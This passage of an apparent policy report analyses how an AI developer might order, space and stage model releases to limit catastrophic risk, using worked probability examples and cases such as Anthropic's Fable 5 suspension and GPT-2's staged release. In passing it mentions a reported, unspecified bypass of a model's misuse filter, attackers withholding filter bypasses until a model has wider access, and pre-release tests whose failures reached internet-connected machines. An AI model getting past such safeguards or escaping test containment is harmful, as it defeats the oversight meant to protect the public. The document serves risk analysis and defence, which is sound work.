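The reply depends on a forecast by a company with an interest in the programme, and the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects one of its premises. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, says Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and criticises Anthropic for asking people to trust results it won't publish in detail. If he is right about the model, the programme gave attackers little they couldn't already get, but it also gave defenders less of a head start.

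The counts of flaws found and fixed can't settle this, because they don't show how many attacks the programme prevented or made possible. In the example, if defenders get the full benefit of A, attackers' gains could raise its own risk from 0.5% to about 1.8% before releasing it first became worse than leaving it out. If slow patching leaves defenders with only a third of the benefit, that limit falls to about 0.6%, which makes the objection about attackers much stronger.

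The other common objection is that vetted access favours large firms. The first partners included several of the world's richest companies, which could use the model to improve their own products while smaller competitors waited. Anthropic replies that these companies maintain software that almost everyone uses, so their repairs protect people who never use the model. In June it also extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare, which the first group largely lacked.

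This is a good reply for small organisations that use the same software as large ones and install its updates, but not for a town council running an old program that no partner maintains. When Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, it said itself that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools.

There is also some evidence that organisations with paid staff benefit sooner. Customers of a separate Anthropic security product used one of the company's public models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic said this was faster than the open-source work largely because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually had to wait for volunteers. A developer that wants A to lower the risk from B should choose early users whose repairs protect many other people, and help any of those users who can't afford to make repairs.

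### Benefits enjoyed along the way

The total risk measures only how likely the developer is to get through all its releases safely. If people also value the benefits they enjoy before a catastrophe, the order of releases can matter even when no release affects another's risk.

Give each release a benefit, b, that people receive if it passes safely. A catastrophe ends everything, so nobody receives the benefits of the release that caused it or of any later one. Now take two releases, X and Y, that are next to each other in the schedule, and swap them. The swap doesn't affect earlier releases. It doesn't affect later ones either, since they go ahead only if both X and Y pass. The developer can therefore compare the two orders by looking at this pair alone:

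X first: (1 − pX) × bX + (1 − pX) × (1 − pY) × bY

Y first: (1 − pY) × bY + (1 − pX) × (1 − pY) × bX

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that X should go first if:

(1 − pX) × pY × bX > (1 − pY) × pX × bY

Dividing both sides by pX × pY puts everything about X on one side and everything about Y on the other:

bX × (1 − pX) / pX > bY × (1 − pY) / pY

Each release has a score, b × (1 − p) / p. If a release comes just before one with a higher score, swapping the two improves the schedule, so the best schedule runs from the highest score to the lowest. Suppose releases A, B and C have benefits of 5, 30 and 20 units.

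| Release | Benefit | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | 2% | 1,470 |
| A | 5 | 0.5% | 995 |
| C | 20 | 3% | 647 |

B now comes before A, even though it is four times as risky. Releasing A first puts B's 30 units at a 0.5% risk, an expected loss of 0.15 units, while releasing B first puts only A's 5 units at a 2% risk, an expected loss of 0.1 units.

The order B, A, C has an expected benefit of 53.19 units, only about 0.05 more than the 53.14 for A, B, C. Even the worst order, C, A, B, gives 52.60. If only final survival counts, the difference disappears.

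A's protective effect matters much more. If A reduces the later risks as in the first table, A, B, C gives 53.73 units and B, A, C gives 53.39. This gap of 0.35 is in the opposite direction and about seven times as large, even before counting the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. If getting through all three releases safely were worth another 1,000 units, the gap would grow by 7.8. Even cutting B's risk only from 2% to 1.9%, with no effect on C, would be enough to put A first. The benefit score is best used only to break ties between releases that don't affect each other.

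*The Unreliable Job Selection and Sequencing Problem* (Agnetis, Leus and colleagues, 2025) credits the score to Mitten in 1960 and Kadane in 1969. In that paper, a machine does a series of paid jobs, any of which may break it permanently. In *Quiz Show Games* (Yao, Lidbetter and Baykal-Gürsoy, 2026), a contestant chooses the order of the questions and must leave after one wrong answer. The paper also allows a consolation prize for the wrong answer, which is added to that question's score. For the developer, the prize is whatever benefit people get from a release before it causes a catastrophe. Even if they got a release's full benefit first, the scores would rise only to 1,500 for B, 1,000 for A and 667 for C, and the order would stay the same.

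The rule applies only if the developer intends to make every release on the list. According to course solutions from MIT OpenCourseWare, a contestant who may answer only one of two questions should choose the one with the larger expected prize, b × (1 − p). A scores higher than C, but a developer that could make only one of these releases would expect 4.98 units from A and 19.4 from C, so on benefits alone it should choose C.

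Deciding which releases to make is harder than ordering them. Agnetis and colleagues prove that if each job has its own cost, no fast method is likely to find the best selection in every large case. Adding the most profitable job at each step can fail even with three jobs. In their example, this method picks a pair with expected earnings of 0.103, while a different pair would earn 0.113. A developer with three releases can avoid this by comparing all eight possible selections.

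### Releases the developer can withdraw

One reason to release B first is that the developer can close B later but can't recall C's weights. If B reveals a serious problem after one month, the developer can shut it down after taking on only about 0.08 percentage points of its 2% risk, and can still keep C's weights private. If C comes first, the developer discovers the problem after C's weights are already out.

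Waiting to publish C keeps a useful choice open only if something might change the developer's mind. A developer that will publish C whatever happens can still avoid the interaction between B and C by running B first and withdrawing it before publishing C.

Governments can also stop a hosted service. According to a notice from Anthropic, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of the company's later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cutting off a company's servers can enforce such a directive, but would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

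Even hosted releases are only partly reversible. Closing B doesn't delete an attack program somebody has already written with it, or recover the weights if thieves have copied them. The developer should ask how much of the danger would end on the day it cut off access.

This rule can conflict with the first one. Some defenders will never qualify for a vetted programme, but open weights would reach them. Suppose publishing C first would help these people protect themselves enough to cut B's risk from 2% to 1%. The overlap between B and C would add its 1% interaction risk, bringing the total to 5.41%, almost the same as the 5.42% from running B first and withdrawing it. The developer should then choose B first, because that order gives it a chance to change its mind about C. If publishing C first reduced the risk much more, that order could be justified, but the developer would need good evidence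 of this effect before taking a step it can't reverse.

### Releases that teach the most

The most informative release should come first if its results will arrive before the next decision and could change it. The benefit comes from being able to repair or cancel a later release. The developer can measure this benefit by comparing releasing together with releasing one at a time.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it would first launch new safeguards with a forthcoming Claude Opus model that did not pose the same level of risk, so that it could improve them before relying on them for a more dangerous model. The Opus release was useful because it exposed the same kind of safeguard to real users on a model where a failure would do less harm.

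A developer may learn little from a safe release. A's users are vetted security teams with few reasons to attack its misuse filter, which is also looser than B's. Six months of A without incident would therefore give the developer almost no evidence of how well B's filter would stop criminals. The developer would learn more by putting B's filter on a weaker model that anyone can use and watching how people try to get past it.

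The lessons also have to come from failures that people survive. Broken filters, suspicious accounts and unsuccessful attacks can all reveal a fault in time to fix it. An irrecoverable catastrophe would reveal it too, but nobody could use the information. The developer should therefore weigh what it is likely to learn from each release against the risk of that release, and not simply choose the one with the most uncertain outcome.

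### Why the riskiest release should not go first

Project managers often give the opposite advice. Astro Teller of Google X, a laboratory for ambitious projects, illustrated it with a plan to put a monkey that recites Shakespeare on a pedestal. The team should train the monkey first, even though building the pedestal is easier, because all the money spent on the pedestal is wasted if nobody can train the monkey.

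Smirnov, Tsetlin and Zorc (2026), in *Moonshots, Monkeys, and Pedestals*, a preliminary paper dated June, examine when this is right. In the simplest case, a team can try each of two parts once and needs both to succeed. It should start with the part with the higher chance of failure per unit of cost. Suppose training the monkey costs 10 and has a 70% chance of failure, while building the pedestal costs 2 and has a 5% chance. Starting with the monkey costs 10.6 on average, because the team pays for the pedestal only if the training works. Starting with the pedestal costs 11.5. If the pedestal cost only 0.5, starting with it would be cheaper, at 10 on average compared with 10.15 for starting with the monkey. So a cheap part can be worth trying first even if it will probably succeed.

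The advice becomes less reliable when a team can keep working on a part without knowing whether it is possible. Each week without success makes the part look less promising. Smirnov and colleagues show that, in their main model, the team should stay with one part until that part succeeds or the team abandons the whole project. When the possible reward is very large, the team should start with whichever part it could finish faster, assuming the part is possible. The chance that a part is possible matters only when the parts tie on speed. The team may well have to build the pedestal first, if there is some doubt that it can be built.

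None of this applies to irrecoverable catastrophes. In the project, whether the monkey can be trained is settled before anyone starts, and trying early reveals the answer while there is still money left to save. Failing early helps only because the team keeps what it hasn't yet spent. If C causes an irrecoverable catastrophe, the developer saves nothing by having postponed A and B.

The two problems are closely related mathematically. *Search and Rescue in the Face of Uncertain Threats* (2019) notes that the job-ordering problem behind the benefit score is connected to a classic problem of testing components one at a time until one fails. A high chance of failure moves a part earlier in the project, because the team wants to discover failure before spending more, but it moves a release later under the benefit score, because people want to enjoy as much as possible before any catastrophe.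 Releasing in the order C, B, A gives 52.65 units of expected benefit, less than either order that ends with C. If A protects the others, this order also leaves the total risk at 5.42% when it could have been 3.66%.

The advice does work for tests before release, where a failure only stops the launch. Suppose B must pass two tests. One checks for a hidden dangerous skill, takes two weeks and has a 10% chance of stopping the release. The other attacks the misuse filter, takes twelve weeks and has a 30% chance of stopping it. The skill test should go first because it has a 5% chance of stopping the release per week of work, against 2.5% for the filter test. That order takes 12.8 weeks on average, compared with 13.4 for the reverse. The calculation assumes that the effects of a failed test stay inside the test environment, which was not true of the tests that Irregular ran in 2026 on machines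 connected to the internet.

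## Releasing together or one at a time

Making the most informative release first helps only if the developer waits long enough to use what it learns before making the next one. Waiting may let the developer cancel a dangerous release, but it also prolongs any risk that the next release would have ended, so making both releases at once is sometimes safer.

### What a gap can teach

Suppose the developer is ready to open B and, for this example only, a second public model, D, behind the same safeguards. There is a 50% chance that the safeguards are bad, in which case each model carries a 10% risk of irrecoverable catastrophe. If they are good, neither model carries any risk. These illustrative numbers replace B's usual 2%.

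If the developer opens both on the same day and the safeguards are bad, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. There is a 50% chance that the safeguards are bad, so the total risk is 9.5%.

Now suppose the developer opens B first and considers D only after B has ended. If the safeguards are bad and B ends without a catastrophe, there is a 60% chance of a visible warning, such as many users getting past the filter. If the warning appears, the developer cancels D.

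| What happens | Chance |
|---|---|
| Bad safeguards, B causes a catastrophe | 5% |
| Bad safeguards, B passes, a warning appears, developer cancels D | 27% |
| Bad safeguards, no warning, B passes, D causes a catastrophe | 1.8% |
| Bad safeguards, no warning, both pass | 16.2% |
| Good safeguards, both pass | 50% |

The total risk is 5% + 1.8% = 6.8%, so the gap removes more than a quarter of the 9.5% risk of opening both models together. In general, the total is 9.5% minus 4.5% × w × s, where w is the chance of a warning and s is the chance that the developer acts on it. If the developer ignores half of its warnings, the total rises to 8.15%. If it never gets a warning, or never acts on one, the total is 9.5%.

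Getting through B safely is hardly any evidence that the safeguards are good, because B would pass nine times out of ten even if they were bad. A safe outcome lowers the chance that they are bad only from 50% to 47.4%, and D's risk from 5% to 4.7%. The absence of a warning is much better evidence when the developer had a good chance of seeing one. If bad safeguards would produce a warning 60% of the time and B passes without one, the chance that they are bad falls to 26.5% and D's risk to 2.6%. The developer should therefore ask what it would have seen if the safeguards were bad, which depends on how many people use B and how closely staff watch them.

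No gap between the releases can bring the total risk below 5%, because B has to run before its users can reveal anything. Only work done before B is released can reduce that 5%.

Warnings can also be wrong. If good safeguards produced a false alarm 20% of the time, the developer would cancel D needlessly in 10% of cases. People would lose D's benefits, but the risk wouldn't increase. A developer that can repair the safeguards loses less, since it can open D later instead of cancelling it. If the repair always works, the total stays at 6.8%.

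The developer can still act on what it learns after opening both models together, because it can close a hosted model early. Suppose the same warning comes halfway through and the developer closes both. The total is again 6.8%, since two models running for half their period create as much exposure as one running for all of it. But if the developer opens the models one at a time, an early warning lets it close B as well as cancel D, which lowers the total to 5.3%.

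Regulators face a problem with a similar structure. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a policy with two decisions. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial. A trial is useful because the regulator can still withdraw the algorithm afterward, and it uses the results to decide whether to do so or to release it. In their model, this policy achieves the best outcome for society. Taxing developers for the harm they might cause does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one expects.

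*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy whose sectors adopt a new technology while society learns how dangerous it is. In the model, the best path is gradual, with adoption starting slowly and speeding up. The abstract of the journal version adds that firms adopt inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage they cause, and that faster technical progress calls for slower adoption if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. A single developer can't use a model of the whole economy to work out how many months to leave between releases. But it has the same reason to distrust the gap it prefers, because it earns the revenue from an early launch while other people bear most of the risk.

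### Tracing an incident to its source

A gap between releases also makes it easier to find the cause of an incident. If attacks increase the week after B and D open, the developer may not know which model the attackers are using. It can close both and lose a useful service, or close one and risk choosing the wrong one. If only B is new, the developer can investigate it first.

Spacing out releases helps less than it seems to in tracing an attack to a model, because a criminal may use B in March and attack in June, after D has been released. The developer may identify the source faster from good records of what customers asked each model than from any gap between releases, though nobody can keep such records for C.

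The US government order that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how a problem with one model can stop another. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Android Authority's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026) describes Fable as essentially a locked-down version of Mythos. The order, dated 12 June, covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

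Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company understood the concern to be about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. If so, Mythos's vetted users lost access because of a suspected fault in the public model. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The government might have suspended Mythos even if Anthropic had launched it months earlier, since it was the more capable of the two at finding and exploiting software flaws. The case is better evidence about warnings. In the learning example, everybody recognises the warning when it appears. Here, Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Before launch, the company and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's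 safeguards without finding a method that broadly defeated them.

Anthropic nevertheless added a filter. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable returned with the new filter, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flagged more harmless coding requests. Stopping, repairing and reopening took less than three weeks, but the government made the decision to stop. A developer that relies on a gap between releases for safety should decide in advance what evidence would make it stop without an order.

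### One crisis at a time

Incident responders can handle only so many incidents at once. Suppose B and D each have a 10% chance of a serious but recoverable incident in their first three months. If the incidents are independent, opening both models together creates a 1% chance that both happen in that period. If a shared fault causes both, the chance may be as high as 10%. Shared safeguards therefore increase the strain on responders as well as the value of learning from one release before the next.

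Some evidence from other fields suggests that organisations struggle when they do too much at once. *The Precautionary Principle when Project Implementation Capacity is Congestible* (Heyes and Kapur, 2022) cites a study of World Bank projects between 1970 and 2017 that found limited capacity was a significant obstacle when several projects ran at the same time. Building a road is very different from containing a cyberattack, so the study supports the general mechanism more than any particular estimate for AI.

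A gap between launches prevents overlapping crises only if incidents tend to come soon after a launch. If incidents are equally likely in any month of a service that runs for two years, a three-month gap barely reduces the chance of an overlap. Hiring more responders, or agreeing in advance which service to close first, would help throughout the two years.

Society may also adapt between releases. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives the rise and fall of pedestrian collisions and smoking in the United Kingdom as examples of societies adjusting to new risks. Those changes took decades, so they don't suggest that societies will adapt much in three months. That is enough time for a bank to install a patch, but not for a country to rewrite its laws or retrain its police.

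### Whether spreading the risk makes it smaller

Investors often reduce risk by spreading their money across many assets, and a developer might hope to do the same with its releases. For example, it could make ten independent releases, each with a 1% chance of causing 100 units of damage, instead of one release with a 1% chance of causing 1,000.

| | Ten small risks | One large risk |
|---|---|---|
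| Expected damage | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of any damage | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance of 200 units or more | 0.43% | 1% |
| Chance of more than 300 units | 0.0002% | 1% |
| Chance of 1,000 units | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

Spreading the risk makes at least some damage almost ten times as likely, but it makes total loss practically impossible. If the damage consists of frauds that banks can reimburse, this is usually a good trade. For a society that could cope with 300 units of damage but not 1,000, spreading the risk would cut the chance of being overwhelmed from 1% to about two in a million.

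This works because each small failure does only a tenth of the damage. An irrecoverable catastrophe can't be divided like that. If each of the ten releases has a 1% chance of causing one, the total risk is 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single release. The developer could instead divide one release into ten parts that carry 0.1% each, but the total would still be about 1%. So diversification can justify spreading recoverable harms, but not accepting more chances of an irrecoverable one.

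It also depends on the small risks being independent. If one shared filter has a 1% chance of failing, and all ten releases fail when it does, the developer faces the risk shown in the right-hand column.

### When correlation helps and when it hurts

*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) examines what happens when separate risks become linked. In its simplest example, one person has a 1/2 chance of dying and another has a 1/4 chance. The relation between the two risks affects the possible outcomes but not the expected number of deaths, which is always 0.75.

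| Relationship | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
| As closely linked as possible | 4/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 |
| Never at the same time | 2/8 | 6/8 | 0 |

Catastrophe aversion is a preference for smaller, more frequent accidents over larger, rarer ones when the expected number of deaths is the same. Someone with this preference would choose the bottom row, while someone who only wanted the best chance of no deaths would choose the middle row. Bernard and colleagues prove that increasing the correlation between two risks with fixed probabilities always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic in this sense.

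The same choice arises with releases. If the harms are recoverable and responders are few, the developer should prefer incidents that don't coincide. If any one failure would be final, the middle row is better because it has the highest chance of avoiding every failure. The combined risk of B and C fell for the same reason, even though their individual risks stayed fixed. A developer therefore needs to say which harm it means before adopting "avoid correlated risks" as a rule.

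Bernard and colleagues say it is not obvious that society should be averse to catastrophes. A death in a large accident is no worse for the person who dies than a death in a small one, and accepting more expected deaths to avoid a large accident sacrifices somebody. The best reply is that large accidents can cause extra deaths by filling hospitals or exhausting repair crews. But the developer can include those deaths in its estimate of the expected harm. It then doesn't need a separate preference for small accidents, which may count the same problem twice.

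The paper also warns about comparing releases in pairs. In one example, three people's risks are uncorrelated in every pair, yet the chance that all three die is 12.5%, rather than the 9.4% it would be if the risks were independent. Similarly, a developer could compare each pair of three releases and still miss a connection that appears only when all three are available. After checking the pairs, the developer should ask what somebody could do with the whole set.

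### The fallacy of large numbers

Another mistaken reason to feel safer with many releases is that good and bad luck will average out. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please him, but said he would accept 100 such bets. He thought he was almost certain to come out ahead.

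He was right about the odds. To finish ahead he needed to win only 34 of the 100 tosses, and the chance of that is over 99%. But the most he could lose had risen from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson considered someone who maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability) and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might lead to. He proved that this person should also refuse the series. After 99 tosses, they would refuse the last one, so 100 tosses are no better for them than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are no better than 98, and so on down to none.

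The colleague should have asked for 100 bets of a hundredth of the size, winning $2 or losing $1 each time. Samuelson makes the same point about insurance. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles its greatest possible loss, but each owner becomes safer when more people share the same ships. Similarly, a developer can make each failure smaller when the harm is recoverable, by giving each customer's system less access to important data or equipment. Splitting responsibility for an irrecoverable catastrophe among more companies would not make the catastrophe smaller.

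Economists still disagree about how widely the theorem applies. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, shows that accepting a long series of good bets can be consistent with expected utility theory, and argues that this is common. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, replies that Ross's conditions exclude the standard assumption that people become less averse to a given risk as they get richer. Under one common version of this assumption, a person needs $401 to accept Samuelson's bet once and $1,103 to accept it eleven times, which is barely enough to cover losing all eleven. Whelan also finds that some people should accept one bet but refuse two, so a developer that approves every release separately may take on a total risk it would have refused.

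The dispute matters less for irrecoverable catastrophes. According to Whelan, Ross's result requires a limit on how bad losing can be and no limit on how good winning can be. The people in Whelan's calculations refuse any bet that might leave them with almost nothing, however small the chance. Taken literally, their rule would forbid every release with any chance of catastrophe, so it would give no guidance to a developer that also risked catastrophe by releasing nothing.

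A simpler difference is that winnings from some tosses can cover losses from others, whereas the benefits of safe releases can't undo a later catastrophe. Samuelson's colleague would almost certainly finish ahead after a hundred bets, but a developer that made a hundred independent releases, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, would have only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

According to a footnote in Samuelson's paper, the colleague in the hundred-toss bet would hear all the results at once, so he couldn't stop partway through or learn from the early tosses. A developer that makes all its releases on one day is in almost the same position. Releasing one at a time improves on this only if the developer can learn something from the early results and is prepared to stop.

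### The case for releasing together

Suppose A and B are both ready for release, and B will replace an older public model that has weaker safeguards. Each month the older model stays public carries a 0.5% chance of irrecoverable catastrophe. If the developer releases A and B together, there is a 1% chance that their incidents will overlap, overwhelm the responders, and make a recoverable problem irrecoverable. Releasing A now and B in three months avoids the overlap but keeps the older model public for those three months.

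The gap carries a risk of 1 − 0.995³ = 1.49%. Opening A and B together is therefore about half a percentage point safer. The two choices would be almost equally risky if the gap were two months, or if the ongoing risk were about 0.33% a month. Neither choice changes the risks that A and B carry on their own.

A better option than either may be to withdraw the older model during the gap. The developer would lose some customers but remove the ongoing risk. If everyone needs a public model, it could release B first and delay A, although hospitals and banks would then spend three more months without the tool. A company that argues for a joint launch because delay is dangerous should show that only the launch can end the danger, and its argument is weaker if it could withdraw the product that causes the danger.

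Learning can justify a longer gap between releases. Separating B and D reduced the risk from 9.5% to 6.8%. An ongoing risk of 0.5% a month would take almost six months to offset that improvement, assuming that ongoing risk stopped at the end of the gap even if the developer cancelled D. If there were no warning to look for, the same six months would add about 3% to the risk.

A joint launch also lets the developer run one testing campaign, put its staff on call once, and brief outside responders once. This saves the most effort when the work covers both releases, as with tests of a filter they share. It saves little when staff have to investigate each release separately. Twelve investigators can all watch B and then all watch D, but if both models are released together, only six can watch each, which makes a warning less likely.

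Another reason to act early is that delay can hold up later work. In Heyes and Kapur's model, a planner can carry out only one project at a time and expects another to arrive soon. By postponing the current project, the planner may learn that it would destroy something valuable, but may also block the next one. They call this reason for acting early "keeping the desk clear". A developer has the same problem if the staff needed for D's launch will be busy with a newer model by the time the gap ends.

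To illustrate their formula, consider a project worth 10 units now or 6 after a delay, which might irreversibly destroy something worth 30. A planner with unlimited capacity should wait whenever the chance of destruction is above 16.7%. If capacity is limited and the next project is equally likely to be half or twice as large, the threshold rises to 18.0%. If the thing at risk is worth 3,000 units instead, both thresholds are about 0.13%, so limited capacity makes almost no difference. Having other projects waiting can be a good reason to hurry when a mistake would be tolerable, but it is a very poor reason when a mistake could be irrecoverable.

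### Choosing between the two

The table below compares the danger that a gap between releases adds with the danger it removes. Both are probabilities of catastrophe when the harm is irrecoverable, but the developer can compare expected damage when it is recoverable. "Shared ignorance" means doubt about something both releases depend on, such as whether a shared filter works. "Ability to stop" includes the chance of getting a warning in time and the willingness to act on it.

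| Type of harm | Shared ignorance | Ability to stop | Cost of the gap | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrecoverable | High | Good | Lower than the risk it removes | One at a time |
| Irrecoverable | High | Good | Higher than the risk it removes | Together, after testing what they share |
| Irrecoverable | High | Poor | Any | Test first, and drop a release if the doubt remains; a gap teaches nothing useful |
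| Irrecoverable | Low | Good or poor | Above zero | Together, unless they interact or could overwhelm responders |
| Recoverable | High | Good | Lower than the damage it prevents | One at a time |
| Recoverable | High | Poor | Any | Use different safeguards for each, and space them if responders are few |
| Recoverable | Low | Good or poor | Lower than the cost of overlapping incidents | One at a time |
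| Recoverable | Low | Good or poor | Higher than the cost of overlapping incidents | Together, with extra responders |

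## Widening access to one release in stages

A gap between two releases lets the developer use what it learns from the first before making the second. It can also learn within a single release by opening B in stages rather than to everybody on one day, admitting more people only if the results meet a standard it wrote down beforehand. Stages are an efficient way to find common faults, but they give very little direct evidence about the rare disasters that make up B's 2% risk.

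### Designing the stages

Suppose B will eventually have 10 million users who all use it every day. The developer might plan four stages. The numbers are again illustrative, and the calculations are this report's own.

| Stage | Who gets access | Users | Length | User-days | Rarest harm likely to appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paid attackers and vetted partners | 1,000 | 4 weeks | 28,000 | 1 in 9,300 user-days |
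| 2 | A random sample of the waiting list | 100,000 | 1 week | 700,000 | 1 in 234,000 |
| 3 | A larger random sample | 1 million | 4 weeks | 28 million | 1 in 9.3 million |
| 4 | Everybody | 10 million | 1 year | 3.65 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion |

A user-day is one person using the model for one day. In the last column, "likely" means a 95% chance that the harm occurs at least once during the stage.

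If risk is proportional to use, the early stages carry little of it. B's 2% risk covers 24 months of service, or 7.3 billion user-days. The first three stages account for about 0.4% of that use, and so for less than 0.01 percentage points of risk. A developer that finds a serious fault in stage 3 and stops would therefore avoid nearly all of B's risk. The early stages' share could be larger, because one capable group may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and it may try to get access as early as it can.

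How long a stage should last depends on how quickly people notice harms. If fraud victims usually take three weeks to notice, a one-week stage ends before most victims complain. The developer can stop admitting people at the end of the week and wait for the complaints before deciding whether to widen access further.

The developer should widen access based on the results of the current stage, not on a set date. Suppose it would tolerate one serious incident per 500,000 user-days but not one per 100,000, and it will widen access if stage 2 produces no more than three. At the unacceptable rate, the stage would produce seven incidents on average, but there is an 8.2% chance of three or fewer, in which case the developer would widen access when it shouldn't. At the tolerable rate, there is a 5.4% chance of more than three, which would cause a needless delay. Running the stage for two weeks instead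 of one, with a limit of six incidents, reduces the chances of these two errors to 1.4% and 2.4%.

Repeating a failed stage without fixing anything makes a model with the unacceptable rate more likely to pass. If the developer allows three attempts at the one-week stage, such a model has a 22.6% chance of passing.

Somebody also needs the authority to close a stage early. Staff on duty at night should be able to switch B off without first persuading the executives who planned the launch. The developer can't switch C off once its weights are public.

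### What a stage can detect

Stage 2 gives 1% of B's users access for a week. A harm that occurs once per 100,000 user-days should appear about seven times in that week, and the chance of missing it is about 0.1%. A harm that occurs once per 100 million user-days has a 99.3% chance of not appearing that week, but it would occur about 36 times in a year of full access.

These figures hold only if staff recognise every incident. If they recognise one in five, they would notice on average 1.4 of the seven common incidents, and the chance that they notice none rises to 25%.

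Making the stage longer doesn't solve the problem. The developer would need about 300 million user-days for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer harm, which would take 100,000 users more than eight years. All 10 million users would reach that total in a month, but by then the developer should expect the harm it was trying to prevent to have happened three times.

An irrecoverable catastrophe is rarer still, so no realistic stage would include one. B's 2% risk works out to about one catastrophe per 361 billion user-days, or one every 99 years at full access.

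A stage can still reveal precursors, the smaller failures that come before a disaster. Suppose somebody gets a serious attack request past B's filter once per 100,000 user-days, and one in 1,000 of these successes leads to real harm. The harm then occurs once per 100 million user-days, so it would almost certainly not occur during stage 2. But staff should see about seven filter failures in that stage and could repair the filter.

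The one-in-1,000 figure is the weak point because the stage can't measure it. If the true figure is one in 100, a year of full access would bring 365 harms instead of 36. Some dangers may also have no precursors for staff to count, such as a hidden skill that nobody has yet asked B to use.

### How much a clean record proves

Developers often point out that none of their earlier releases caused a catastrophe. To see how much this proves, take n similar, independent releases, each with the same unknown risk p. The chance that all of them pass safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that would still produce this record at least 5% of the time is:

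p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten safe releases, the upper limit on the risk of each release is 25.9% at 95% confidence, so the developer can't rule out from that record alone that each one carried a risk of about one in four.

| Releases without a catastrophe | Highest risk per release at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 99 | 3.0% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 598 | 0.5% |

The last three rows correspond to the risks of C, B and A. To show from experience alone that releases like B carry no more than a 2% risk, the developer would need 149 of them without a catastrophe. If the risk were 2%, the developer would have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe over those 149 releases.

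The 26% figure is an upper limit on the risk of each release, not an estimate of it. Most people think the risk of past releases was lower, but they base this on other evidence, such as tests of what the models could do. The claim of safety has to rest on that evidence because the record of safe releases is too short to support it. The formula also assumes that the releases are alike, so ten safe releases of weaker models provide even less evidence about a stronger one.

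By the same calculation, if a stage has no incidents in 700,000 user-days, the true rate could still be one per 234,000 user-days, which would mean about 15,600 incidents in a year of full access.

### Why early users can mislead

Vetting makes an early stage safer but less informative, because it keeps out the people most likely to cause harm.

Suppose one in every 100,000 people who want to use B is a serious attacker. The full 10 million users would then include 100 attackers, and a random sample of 100,000 would include one on average. If the developer vets the sample and keeps out 19 of every 20 attackers, there is a 95% chance that the stage includes none. A week without attacks would then show only that the vetted security teams and software companies behave well, which the developer already knew.

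Attackers may also hide what they can do. Someone who finds a way past B's filter in stage 2 has good reason not to use it until the model has 10 million users, because there will be more to gain and staff will have more accounts to watch.

In stage 1, the developer can partly make up for the lack of real attackers by paying people to imitate them. A paid attacker can show that a hole exists but not how often criminals would find it, so the results can't be used in the user-day arithmetic. The random sample in stage 2 brings in some real attackers while the number of users is still small. This adds some risk, but stage 2 is the first to include users nobody handpicked.

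Vetted users are much better at revealing when safeguards get in the way of honest work, because they have real jobs to do and will complain if a filter stops them. The developer should judge each stage on what its users can reveal.

### How three releases widened

The best-known early staged release is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use it for disinformation and spam, so it first published the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and published the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

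Anyone could download the early versions of GPT-2, so its staged release avoided the problem of vetted users. But each early stage tested a weaker model than the one OpenAI was worried about, and criminals who ignore a small model may still want a larger one. By August, two researchers outside the company had published their own model, about the same size as the largest GPT-2. This reduced the marginal risk of OpenAI's last step, regardless of what OpenAI had learned from the earlier ones.

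GPT-5.6 had a very different first stage in 2026. OpenAI had planned a wide launch, but at the US government's request it released the model first to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026). Republic World's *OpenAI's New GPT-5.6 Models Are Here* reports that officials approved each of about 20 companies, and that more would follow if further testing raised no concerns. The model became public 13 days later, on 9 July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls it the first US frontier model cleared through a government access process.

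Suppose each of the 20 companies had 500 people using the model every day. Together they would have produced 130,000 user-days. A harm that occurs once per 100,000 user-days would have had a 27% chance of not appearing, and a much rarer one would almost certainly not have appeared.

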